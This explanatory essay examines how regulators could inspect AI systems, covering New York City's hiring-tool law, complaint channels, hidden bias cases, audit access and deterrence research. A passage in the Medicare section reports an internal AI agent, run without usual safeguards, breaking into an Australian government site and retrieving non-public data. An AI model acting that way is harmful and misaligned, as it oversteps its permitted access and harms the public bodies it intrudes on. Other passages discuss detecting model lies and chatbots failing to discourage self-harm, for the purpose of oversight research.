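*Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists three duties for employers that use an AI hiring tool. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool, what it assesses and how to ask for an alternative. They need not provide an alternative unless another law requires it. The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

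For the bias audit, the auditor calculates the share of candidates of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

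Employers also have a lot of control over whether the law applies to them. Under DCWP's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two hospitals could use identical software but only one be covered, and a candidate would have no way of knowing which.

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have been breaking the law, or they may have had no such tool, decided that the law did not cover theirs, or sent notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer is complying but not that it is failing to comply. This also undermines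 complaints, because a candidate who finds no audit cannot tell whether there is anything to complain about.

Job candidates cannot sue under New York City's Local Law 144, so enforcement depends on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Wright and colleagues understood the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, and they knew of no complaints when they published. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in the first two years.

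New Yorkers do complain about other things. A city law on apartment brokers' fees drew more than 2,000 complaints and inquiries to the same department in its first year, according to The Real Deal's *FARE Act generates thousands of complaints, tenant refunds in first year* (2026). Tenants know when a broker has charged them a fee, and may get the money back. The city's rules on stating pay in job advertisements had drawn 858 inquiries and 61 claims by December 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Number of complaints received regarding noncompliance with wage transparency laws* (2024), and anyone reading an advertisement can see when the salary is missing. Inquiries are not the same as complaints, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap.

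### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75 per cent of the calls, which never reached DCWP. The department's website also gave unclear instructions on how to complain.

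According to the vendor's post, three of 12 test calls went to the right place. With so small a sample, the true share of misrouted calls could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. Even the lower figure would be poor for a system that depends on complaints. But misrouting cannot be the main reason so few complaints were received. If three-quarters of all complaints were misrouted, the two received would mean that people made about eight, which is still very few for a city with millions of workers. Most candidates either did not know that they could complain or saw no reason to.

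The auditors also tested how well DCWP examined companies. DCWP had reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP's reviewers had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP had received only two complaints, so it can hardly have chosen all 32 companies in response to complaints. The failure was therefore mostly in how it inspected companies, rather than in how it took in complaints. If better call routing had brought in 200 complaints, they would have gone to reviewers who were missing most of the problems.

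A review of posted audits also cannot catch an employer that has posted nothing. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies, even though more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, some of it automated. The team spent hundreds of hours searching because DCWP keeps no public register. Some employers had also replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it harder to investigate a complaint about an earlier year.

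### What the department has done since

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, the department promised to route complaints about hiring tools properly, train staff across its divisions and write down its procedures. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. That last promise could make the most difference, because a demonstration can show how recruiters use a score, which a posted audit does not.

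Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities.

There is little public evidence that these resources are being used to enforce Local Law 144, the city's hiring-tool law. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases against delivery platforms and employment agencies, but none under Local Law 144. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes no changes to the rules on hiring tools. The new data division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery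 workers and will focus on wages and hours, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

This could still change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn Levine presented an AI strategy that relies heavily on enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for such enforcement.

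The department no longer relies on complaints alone to enforce paid leave rules. In February it sent warnings to 56,000 employers and announced a data-driven approach to enforcement (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Announces Major Expansion of Protected Time Off* (2026)). In a national survey, between 46 and 63 per cent of employees with paid sick leave had used it. DCWP now treats much lower use in an employer's payroll records as a sign of a likely violation, according to the National Law Review. This approach would be harder to apply to hiring tools, because employers keep payroll records anyway, but a missing bias audit may only mean that the employer has no tool that the law covers.

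### Making complaints work better

Some of New York's problems are fairly easy to fix. Complaints under the city's law on predictable work schedules rose from 159 in 2023 to 206 in 2024 after it improved its online reporting system, and officials attributed the rise partly to the new system (citymeetings.nyc's *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years* (2025)). For AI, a complaint form could ask for the employer, the job and the date, and the authority could then work out which tool was involved and whether the law covers it.

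More complaints also mean more work for inspectors. The City of New York reported that complaints referred to DCWP for inspection rose by 22 per cent in the 2024 fiscal year, to 4,323, while the median response time doubled to 20 days. Problems with a new computer system caused part of the delay. But an authority that makes it easier to complain without hiring more inspectors may just end up with a longer queue.

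An authority's requirements for complainants also matter. According to the City of New York, DCWP requires consumers to request mediation and document their claims. That is reasonable for a complaint about a broker's fee, which leaves a receipt, but a rejected applicant asked for the same would have only the rejection email to send.

Organisations can complain on people's behalf. Weil argued that an effective workplace organisation has to help solve the public goods problem and make it easier for individual workers to use their rights. Unions seem to do both. Weil and colleagues found that the rate of complaints to government was eight times as high with unionisation, though unionised workplaces may differ in other ways, so unions may not have caused all of the difference. If an underpaid worker's chance of reporting rose eightfold from 1.4 per cent, the chance of at least one report from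 ten such workers would rise from 13 to about 70 per cent.

Job applicants have no union and rarely meet each other, so another kind of organisation would have to file complaints for them. Gerchick's team included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and had already done much of the searching needed for a good complaint about missing audits. A group like the ACLU could also collect rejections from many applicants and compare them, which no single applicant can do.

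Whistleblowers, such as the hospital's recruiters, can report what applicants never see. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* includes them among those who set off fire alarms in the original theory. They also have the most to lose, and one remedy is for the authority to file the complaint itself. New York City's human rights commission opened most of the complaints under the city's pay-transparency rules this way, acting on anonymous tips, so no employee had to be named. In the article that The Regulatory Review summarises, however, the legal scholar Daiquiri Steele argues that retaliation has made it hard for agencies to create workplaces where people feel able to speak up, and she proposes regular compliance checks instead.

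Authorities can also learn more by pooling complaints. If one tenant complains that her landlord's chatbot ignored a gas leak, the landlord may treat it as a misunderstanding. But if tenants of 12 housing associations make the same complaint, the fault is probably in the product the associations share. To spot this pattern, authorities need a common register that records the provider and version of the system as well as the landlord's name.

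With enough repeated complaints, an authority could also adapt the method for fallen trees to estimate which groups of users report least readily, and give more weight to complaints from those groups. New York's parks department already uses such estimates in its operational decisions. AI complaints would be harder to model because the method assumes a steady rate of reports, and a news story about a chatbot could produce a hundred in a day. The method also cannot detect a fault until someone reports it.

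## Harms that complainants cannot see

Better forms and hotlines help only people who already suspect that something has gone wrong. Victims of a hidden harm don't suspect it or can't confirm it, so an AI system can harm thousands of people without drawing a complaint. Harms stay hidden for four main reasons, which call for different kinds of inspection.

Some people do not know that an organisation has used AI on them. For example, a family whose benefits stop during an investigation may never learn that a fraud-scoring model flagged them.

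Some people know they are dealing with AI but cannot judge the result. Suppose a tenant asks a housing chatbot how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent. If it tells her one month and the correct answer is two, she will probably accept the answer and not complain.

A difference between groups may be visible only across many cases. The rejected applicant could know about the hospital's tool and even see her own score, but she would need hundreds of other people's results to find out whether it rejects more women than men.

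A system can also pose a risk that has not yet harmed anyone. The chatbot might reveal one tenant's messages to any other tenant who typed the right request, but there is no victim to complain until somebody types it.

Telling people that AI is in use, as EU law now requires for chatbots, helps those who did not know about the system. But it does not help the tenant check the notice period or the applicant compare herself with the other applicants.

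### A gap that no applicant can see

Suppose the hospital's tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women. It rejects 760 of every 1,000 women, 60 more than it would at the men's rate. None of the 760 can tell whether she is one of the 60. If all of them blamed the gap for their rejection, about 11 in 12 would be wrong.

An inspector with everyone's results is in a much better position. The standard error measures how far chance alone typically moves the observed gap between two groups:

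SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76/1,000), or about 0.02, so the gap of 0.06 is about three standard errors. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in 400 samples.

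With 50 men and 50 women, the standard error is about 0.09, and the same gap is only two-thirds of that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. An inspector would need roughly 850 applicants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

A hospital with 50 applicants in each group could study its own records in good faith and find no sign of harm. Twenty such hospitals using the same tool together have 1,000 applicants in each group, but probably only the provider or a public authority can combine their records. An inspector investigating a complaint about one hospital should therefore ask for the logs of all the tool's customers.

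Those logs need to include the post each person applied for. If more women apply for the posts with the fewest vacancies, the combined figures will show a gap between men and women even if the tool treats them alike for every post. Comparing applicants for the same post avoids this problem but makes the samples smaller again.

The logs may also not record who belongs to which group. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, point out that EU privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act allows an exception where such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it is still uncertain how the two laws interact.

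The "impact ratio" that New York City requires employers to publish cannot replace this calculation. In the example, the ratio is 0.24/0.30, or exactly 0.8, which is not below the level that US agencies treat as evidence of adverse impact, even though the gap is almost certainly real. A small employer that selected 15 of 50 men and 9 of 50 women would have a ratio of 0.6, which looks much worse but could easily be due to chance.

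### Dutch student grants: exposed by journalists

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple scoring rule to help decide whom to check for false claims. Students scored higher if they were younger, attended vocational education or lived near their parents. The rule used neither machine learning nor ethnic origin, but it disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. According to Holstege and colleagues, this went unnoticed for over ten years and affected more than 350,000 students.

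DutchNews' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that one student got a clue to the possible profiling by accident. DUO's email accusing him of fraud also went to 29 others, most of whom had an ethnic minority background. He won in court over the €10,000 that DUO wanted back. Lawyers in two cases from 2021 and 2022 also warned the agency about possible ethnic profiling, and one student made a formal complaint of discrimination. So people did complain, but to the organisation responsible, which did not investigate the pattern.

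Journalists exposed the pattern in DUO's fraud checks in June 2023 by combining cases that individual lawyers had seen separately. They approached 70 lawyers, and 32 shared information about 376 court cases. In 367 of these the student had a migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). This was a strong warning sign, but the cases covered only students who had gone to court, so they could not establish how DUO had chosen whom to check. DUO also kept no data on students' origins.

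The education minister scrapped the risk profile and switched to random checks. The government apologised in March 2024, after a review by the consultancy PwC. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that DUO knew as early as 2010 that its staff mainly picked vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames for home visits. Nobody changed the selection method in response.

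Firm numbers became available only in May 2024, when the national statistics office supplied figures on students' origins. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by the foundation Algorithm Audit, analysed them. It used data from 2014 to compare students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin. The rule was twice as likely to label the first group high-risk, and staff were 6.2 times as likely to pick them for a home visit. Students in the first group were also three times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse.

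Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* describes how DUO staff supplemented the score by looking through students' social media and checking who else lived at the address. An inspector who tested only the scoring rule would have missed the larger disparity, which arose when staff acted on the scores.

The Dutch privacy regulator found that DUO had based its risk factors on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, DataGuidance reports. A state commission has since advised against this kind of profiling. It warned that authorities often deal with visible discrimination, but subtler forms persist (Cursor's *State Commission*).

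### Police facial recognition: exposed by a commissioned test

British police use facial recognition to compare images of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs. They run an estimated 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. People who are wrongly matched may never find out, so they are unlikely to complain.

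The bias came to light because the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. The false positive rate was 5.5 per cent for Black subjects, 4 per cent for Asian subjects and 0.04 per cent for white subjects, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias in police facial recognition about 20 months after the Home Office did. A minister's written answer to Parliament, the Home Office's *Police* (2026), dates the first findings to March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September, and police forces later argued against a measure that addressed it, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The ICO did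 not hear of it until late November 2025. At 25,000 searches a month, police would have run about half a million searches in those 20 months.

The ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police about their use of data, but nobody had told it about the bias. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Regular contact does not guarantee that organisations will disclose problems. An inspector who routinely demanded every existing test report could have found this bias without running any tests.

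### The Medicare portal: disclosed by the company

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had set the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, so no patient had reason to complain.

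Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents released to parliament:

- **19 June:** the agent breaks in, at about 4 or 5 in the morning Australian time.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a government address meant for security tips from the public.
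- **11 September:** government security staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now heard about the breach, nine days after the email.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened, and at least 29 afterwards. Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion, and an inquiry is to examine why.

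The timing of an inspection would have mattered here. If an inspector had asked OpenAI in July for a list of known incidents, the list might well have omitted the breach, because the company may not yet have found it. In that case, only a search of the logs would have revealed it. A request for the same list in late August should have revealed it immediately.

Other governments also depend on companies to disclose such incidents. 高 reports that a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of that incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information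 from their report.

### Matching methods to harms

No single inspection method can reveal every hidden harm. The table lists the reasons harms stay hidden and the methods most likely to expose them in each case.

| Why nobody complains | Methods most likely to help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People do not know about the system | Operator's purchase records and decision logs | The operator may not list every system |
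| People cannot judge the result | Direct tests with known answers; outcome follow-up | Test questions may differ from real ones |
| The difference appears only across many cases | Log analysis; paired test applications | Logs may lack data on groups; pairs miss indirect bias |
| The risk has not yet caused harm | Direct model tests; searching logs for near misses | Testers must think of the right danger |

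An inspector needs far fewer cases with paired test applications than with ordinary logs, because the two applicants in each pair are identical except for one feature, such as the name. Suppose that for 6 per cent of applications, the hospital's tool would accept a man but reject an identical woman, and that it never does the reverse. In 100 pairs, an inspector would expect about six in which the tool selected only the man. If names made no difference, six mismatches would all favour the same sex only 1 time in 32. The applications have to be borderline, because a tool that accepts every outstanding candidate will accept both applicants in an outstanding pair.

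DUO's scoring rule used a student's age, course and distance from their parents, but not name or origin, so paired tests that changed only the name would have produced identical scores. The bias arose because students with a migration background more often attended vocational education and lived close to their parents. Paired tests could still have caught staff who picked students by surname.

Inspectors can find this indirect bias by analysing logs, and they can do part of the analysis without data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues used a program that divided the 2014 students into clusters according to how often DUO's rule labelled them high-risk. The rule labelled half the students in one cluster high-risk, compared with 19 and 3 per cent in the other two. They estimated from official statistics that 41 per cent of the students in the most heavily flagged cluster had a non-European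 migration background, against 17 and 10 per cent in the others. An inspector can use the program to find a group that may be suffering unfair treatment, but someone still has to work out who is in the group and whether the difference is justified.

Outcome follow-up means finding out what happened to people after the system's decision. A housing inspector could ask a sample of tenants whether the chatbot's advice turned out to be right, or have a lawyer check old conversations. But the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. DUO had reviewed only 3,179 of the nearly 300,000 students in the researchers' data, and it had not chosen them evenly. Algorithm Audit could not tell whether fraud was really more common in any group, because DUO's random sample was too small. The hospital has the same problem, because it cannot observe how well a rejected applicant would have done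 the job.

Inspectors who test a model directly choose the inputs themselves, so they can look for dangers that nobody has yet encountered. They could try to extract another tenant's messages from the chatbot before a real user does. They can also ask it about notice periods and check its answers against the law.

How much access inspectors need depends on what they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model's inner workings it could see. When the auditors estimated the gap between two groups, seeing inside the model reduced their average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor was large enough.

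The results were very different for detecting a developer that passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors that saw only the model's final predictions did no better than chance, and seeing its internal layers helped a lot. Both experiments used small, artificial models, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial hiring tool. Still, for a suspected gap between men and women, an authority should probably argue for more records before arguing for the model's weights.

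Inside access also helped auditors detect lies by large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors with 3,000 replies but no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90. Those with only 100 replies and access to one layer scored 0.92, and those with both 3,000 replies and access to one layer scored 0.98. But the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditors had not been trained on, even with full access and the most data. An inspector should therefore not treat a clean result from such a detector as proof that a model is honest.

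Logs can also be false. An inspector could guard against this by submitting a few test applications under invented names, then checking that they appear in the hospital's logs with the right results.

### Harms that users notice first

Planned audits also miss some harms, and complaints can reveal some of these. Suppose the housing chatbot fails badly in one conversation in 10,000. An inspector who tries 200 test conversations has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If tenants have 100,000 conversations a year, about ten of those conversations will fail, and the authority needs only one complaint to learn of the problem.

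Users also come across situations that inspectors don't think of. A blind tenant will discover within minutes that her screen reader cannot read the chatbot's repair form, while a sighted inspector may never test the form with a screen reader. Some tenants will switch between two languages mid-sentence, or return to a conversation they started three weeks earlier.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) discusses news reports of people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. Some families have sued, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. An audit that asks a chatbot one question at a time could miss a safeguard that weakens over months of conversation.

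Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people. Three were reports of safety tests, so planned testing had also found some of the problem. The other three described harm to many people, and one of them drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

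The researchers estimated that the 2025 entries represented about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these conversations must come from the entries about large numbers of people. Individual reports alerted the public to the danger, but estimating its scale required data that only companies hold.

The rise from two entries to 12 does not prove that chatbots became more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such counts mix together how widely people use a system, how often it causes harm and how readily people report it. In simplified form:

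reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

Any of the three could have grown between 2024 and 2025. News-based databases also capture sudden, dramatic events covered in English more often than slow, widespread harm. Almost none of the harm from a gap like the one in the hospital's hiring tool is reported, so the number of reports would barely change if the gap doubled.

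## How inspection deters violations

The hypothetical city agency can directly correct faults in at most 100 of its 1,000 AI systems each year. Compliance among the other 900 depends largely on what their operators expect to happen if they break the rules.

### The basic calculation

The standard model of this decision comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and resources in other ways. For a company that cares only about average gains and losses, this means that it complies if

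p × F > S

where p is the chance that the authority catches a breach in a given year, F is the penalty, and S is what the company saves each year by breaking the rule.

Suppose the hospital could save $50,000 a year by skipping the monitoring that the law requires for its hiring tool, and that the chance of getting caught each year is 2 per cent. The penalty would have to exceed $50,000/0.02, or $2.5 million, to make compliance worthwhile. Even a $1 million fine would have an expected cost of only $20,000 a year, which is less than the hospital would save.

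The chance of getting caught, p, is the chance that the agency inspects the system multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds the breach. If the agency inspects 10 per cent of systems and its inspectors find 20 per cent of breaches in the systems they inspect, p is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. The agency could raise p to 8 per cent by inspecting 400 systems a year instead of 100, or by training its inspectors to find 80 per cent of breaches. Either would cut the necessary penalty to $625,000, and training may well cost less than 300 extra inspections. These figures hold only if the agency penalises every breach it finds, and many authorities do not.

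Becker pointed out that catching offenders uses staff and equipment, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to inspect very rarely and impose enormous fines. But laws cap fines, and a housing association with $1 million in the bank cannot pay $2.5 million.

Judges often said that the certainty of detection deters people more than the severity of punishment. In Becker's model, this can be true only of offenders who like taking risks, because doubling the probability of detection and halving the fine leaves the average penalty unchanged. Another possible explanation is that managers ignore small chances, in which case a 2 per cent chance of a $2.5 million fine would deter them less than the average penalty of $50,000 suggests.

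### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 another economist, Winston Harrington, described a pattern in US pollution control that the basic model could not easily explain. Inspections were infrequent, and most states rarely fined the violators they found, yet people believed that firms complied much of the time. In that model, a firm has little reason to comply if p × F is close to zero.

Harrington argued that regulators can get more compliance out of limited penalties by watching past violators more closely. Suppose the law caps fines at $100,000, every operator saves $50,000 a year by breaking a rule, and an inspection always finds the breach. If the agency spreads its 100 inspections evenly over 1,000 systems, each operator faces an expected fine of only $10,000, so nobody complies.

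Now suppose the agency puts every violator it catches on a watch list for five years. Each year it inspects 75 of the 125 systems on the list and 25 of the other 875. Operators on the list have a 60 per cent chance of an inspection and an expected fine of $60,000, so they comply. Each of the 25 inspections of unlisted systems finds a violation, and those 25 new entries a year keep the list at 125. With the same number of inspections, compliance rises from zero to 125 systems, while the number of fines falls from 100 a year to 25.

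In this example most operators still break the rule, so a watch list can explain some compliance despite rare fines, but not near-universal compliance. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's results also depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had people play firms in a laboratory. The participants' behaviour changed less sharply between the two groups than the theory predicts.

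US air pollution regulators escalate fines for plants with serious past violations. An early draft by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019) describes a Texas oil refinery that became a "high priority violator" in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. The next year, a minor release drew twice the fine that similar releases had drawn before. The refinery left the list only after investing twice in pollution control. In the published version, *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell and colleagues (2020) estimated that pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher if regulators imposed the same total fines without escalation. This figure comes from simulating how plants would behave under different rules, so it depends on their model of plants' decisions.

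The puzzle may also be smaller than Harrington thought. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found little evidence that compliance had been high. In Norway, 79 per cent of pollution inspections between 1997 and 2002 found a violation, but only 12 per cent found a major one. The regulator usually sent a warning letter first and took no further action if the firm fixed the problem. Firms that ignored warnings about serious violations faced a real threat of prosecution, and serious violations rarely persisted. Becker's model predicts roughly this pattern, because firms risked little by committing minor breaches but could face heavy penalties if serious ones persisted.

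Other explanations don't involve a watch list. Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999) suggests that an agency may tolerate breaches in some areas in return for better compliance in others. Managers may also want to obey the law or cooperate with regulators. *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on environmental enforcement, cites research in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance. At companies with such managers, a larger fine could improve compliance less than the formula implies, or even reduce it.

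### The California experiment

It is hard to tell whether inspections work because inspectors often go where something has just gone wrong. Suppose a warehouse that normally has 10 injuries a year has 20 in a bad year and is inspected as a result. If injuries then fall back to 10, the inspection will seem to have halved them even if it changed nothing. Random selection avoids this problem because the inspected workplaces are then no more likely than others to have just had a bad year.

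Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 workplaces that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. They matched each chosen workplace with the eligible one in the same industry and part of California that was closest in number of employees.

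The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that employers keep for safety regulators. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order employers to keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace becomes safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large US factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

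Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the controls, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that include declines as small as 2 per cent for injuries and 8 per cent for costs. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

They found no sign that inspections led to job losses. According to Levine's testimony to Congress (2012), 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 per cent of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment was 2.7 per cent higher at inspected firms, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 5.8 per cent, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker, with an interval from −8.4 to 8.8 per cent.

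The study is not quite a randomised trial. The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn, but not the full list it had drawn them from, so they built a control group by matching. Some controls may have been drawn but not inspected, since inspectors had some discretion. For these reasons, CLEAR, a US Department of Labor initiative that assesses research, rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". The two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

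The design also cannot measure general deterrence. Both groups knew that Cal/OSHA might inspect them. If that threat made every employer in the state a little safer, it would have lowered injuries in both groups, and comparing them would not show the effect. The sample covers only random inspections of single-site firms with at least 10 employees. About half of US workplace safety inspections at the time followed complaints or accidents, and those may work better or worse.

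### Smaller effects in federal data

The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, with weaker results. OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates and often used a lottery to decide which to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. This time the researchers had the full list of entrants, so they could compare workplaces selected in a lottery with those in the same lottery that were not.

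Workplaces that OSHA chose for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the following three years. For those that inspectors visited, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5-in-100 threshold for statistical significance. As in California, inspections had no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

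The true effect may be somewhat larger. About a quarter of the workplaces not selected in the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, which makes the two groups more alike. The injury figures also came from employers' own logs, which the researchers had avoided using in California. If inspections led employers to record more of their injuries, the logs would understate the improvement.

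Even a small effect can justify an inspection. The estimated 4 per cent reduction amounts to 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Elsewhere, the same researchers use a figure of about $50,000 per injury. At that rate, the reduction is worth about $40,000, while an inspection costs OSHA $3,400 on average. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on safety.

Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same federal programme by comparing workplaces just above and just below the injury rate at which OSHA gave priority for inspection. The two groups were much alike, but those above the cutoff were far more likely to be inspected, so the comparison is close to a randomised experiment. Inspections reduced the rate of cases involving time off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job in the following calendar year. Li and Singleton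 found no effect on other kinds of cases or in later years, whereas the decline in California seemed to last.

These results suggest that inspections make the inspected workplaces safer, but probably by less than the 9 per cent found in California, and perhaps not for long. Several older studies found no effect, though their inspected and uninspected workplaces may not have been comparable.

### Deterring those who are not inspected

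If an inspection improves only the system examined, the city agency's inspections can never improve most of its 1,000 systems. A great deal therefore depends on whether news or fear of inspection changes anyone else's behaviour.

Safety inspections seem to affect the same company's other sites. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used the federal inspection lottery to follow these sites, and found that one extra inspection reduced serious injuries there by 2.2 per cent over four years. Among the company's sites in the same part of the country, the decline was 7.7 per cent. The study detected no effect on other companies, even close neighbours in the same industry.

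The neighbours may never have heard about the inspection. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier study by Johnson, which found that OSHA's press releases about penalties improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry. They also cite research in which inspections of polluters and fast-food restaurants improved compliance among their neighbours. An AI authority that wants other operators to take notice should therefore probably publish its findings and name the product involved. A report about one of the forty housing associations with the same chatbot would concern all of them, even though they have different owners.

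Tax authorities have tested the threat of inspection more directly. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more income. Some of the letters went to people who had not been audited the year before, so this is evidence that the threat alone can work.

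The letters stated either a 50 or a 100 per cent chance of an audit, and the 2010 working paper by Kleven and colleagues reports that the higher chance had the larger effect. The changes were still modest for such high probabilities.

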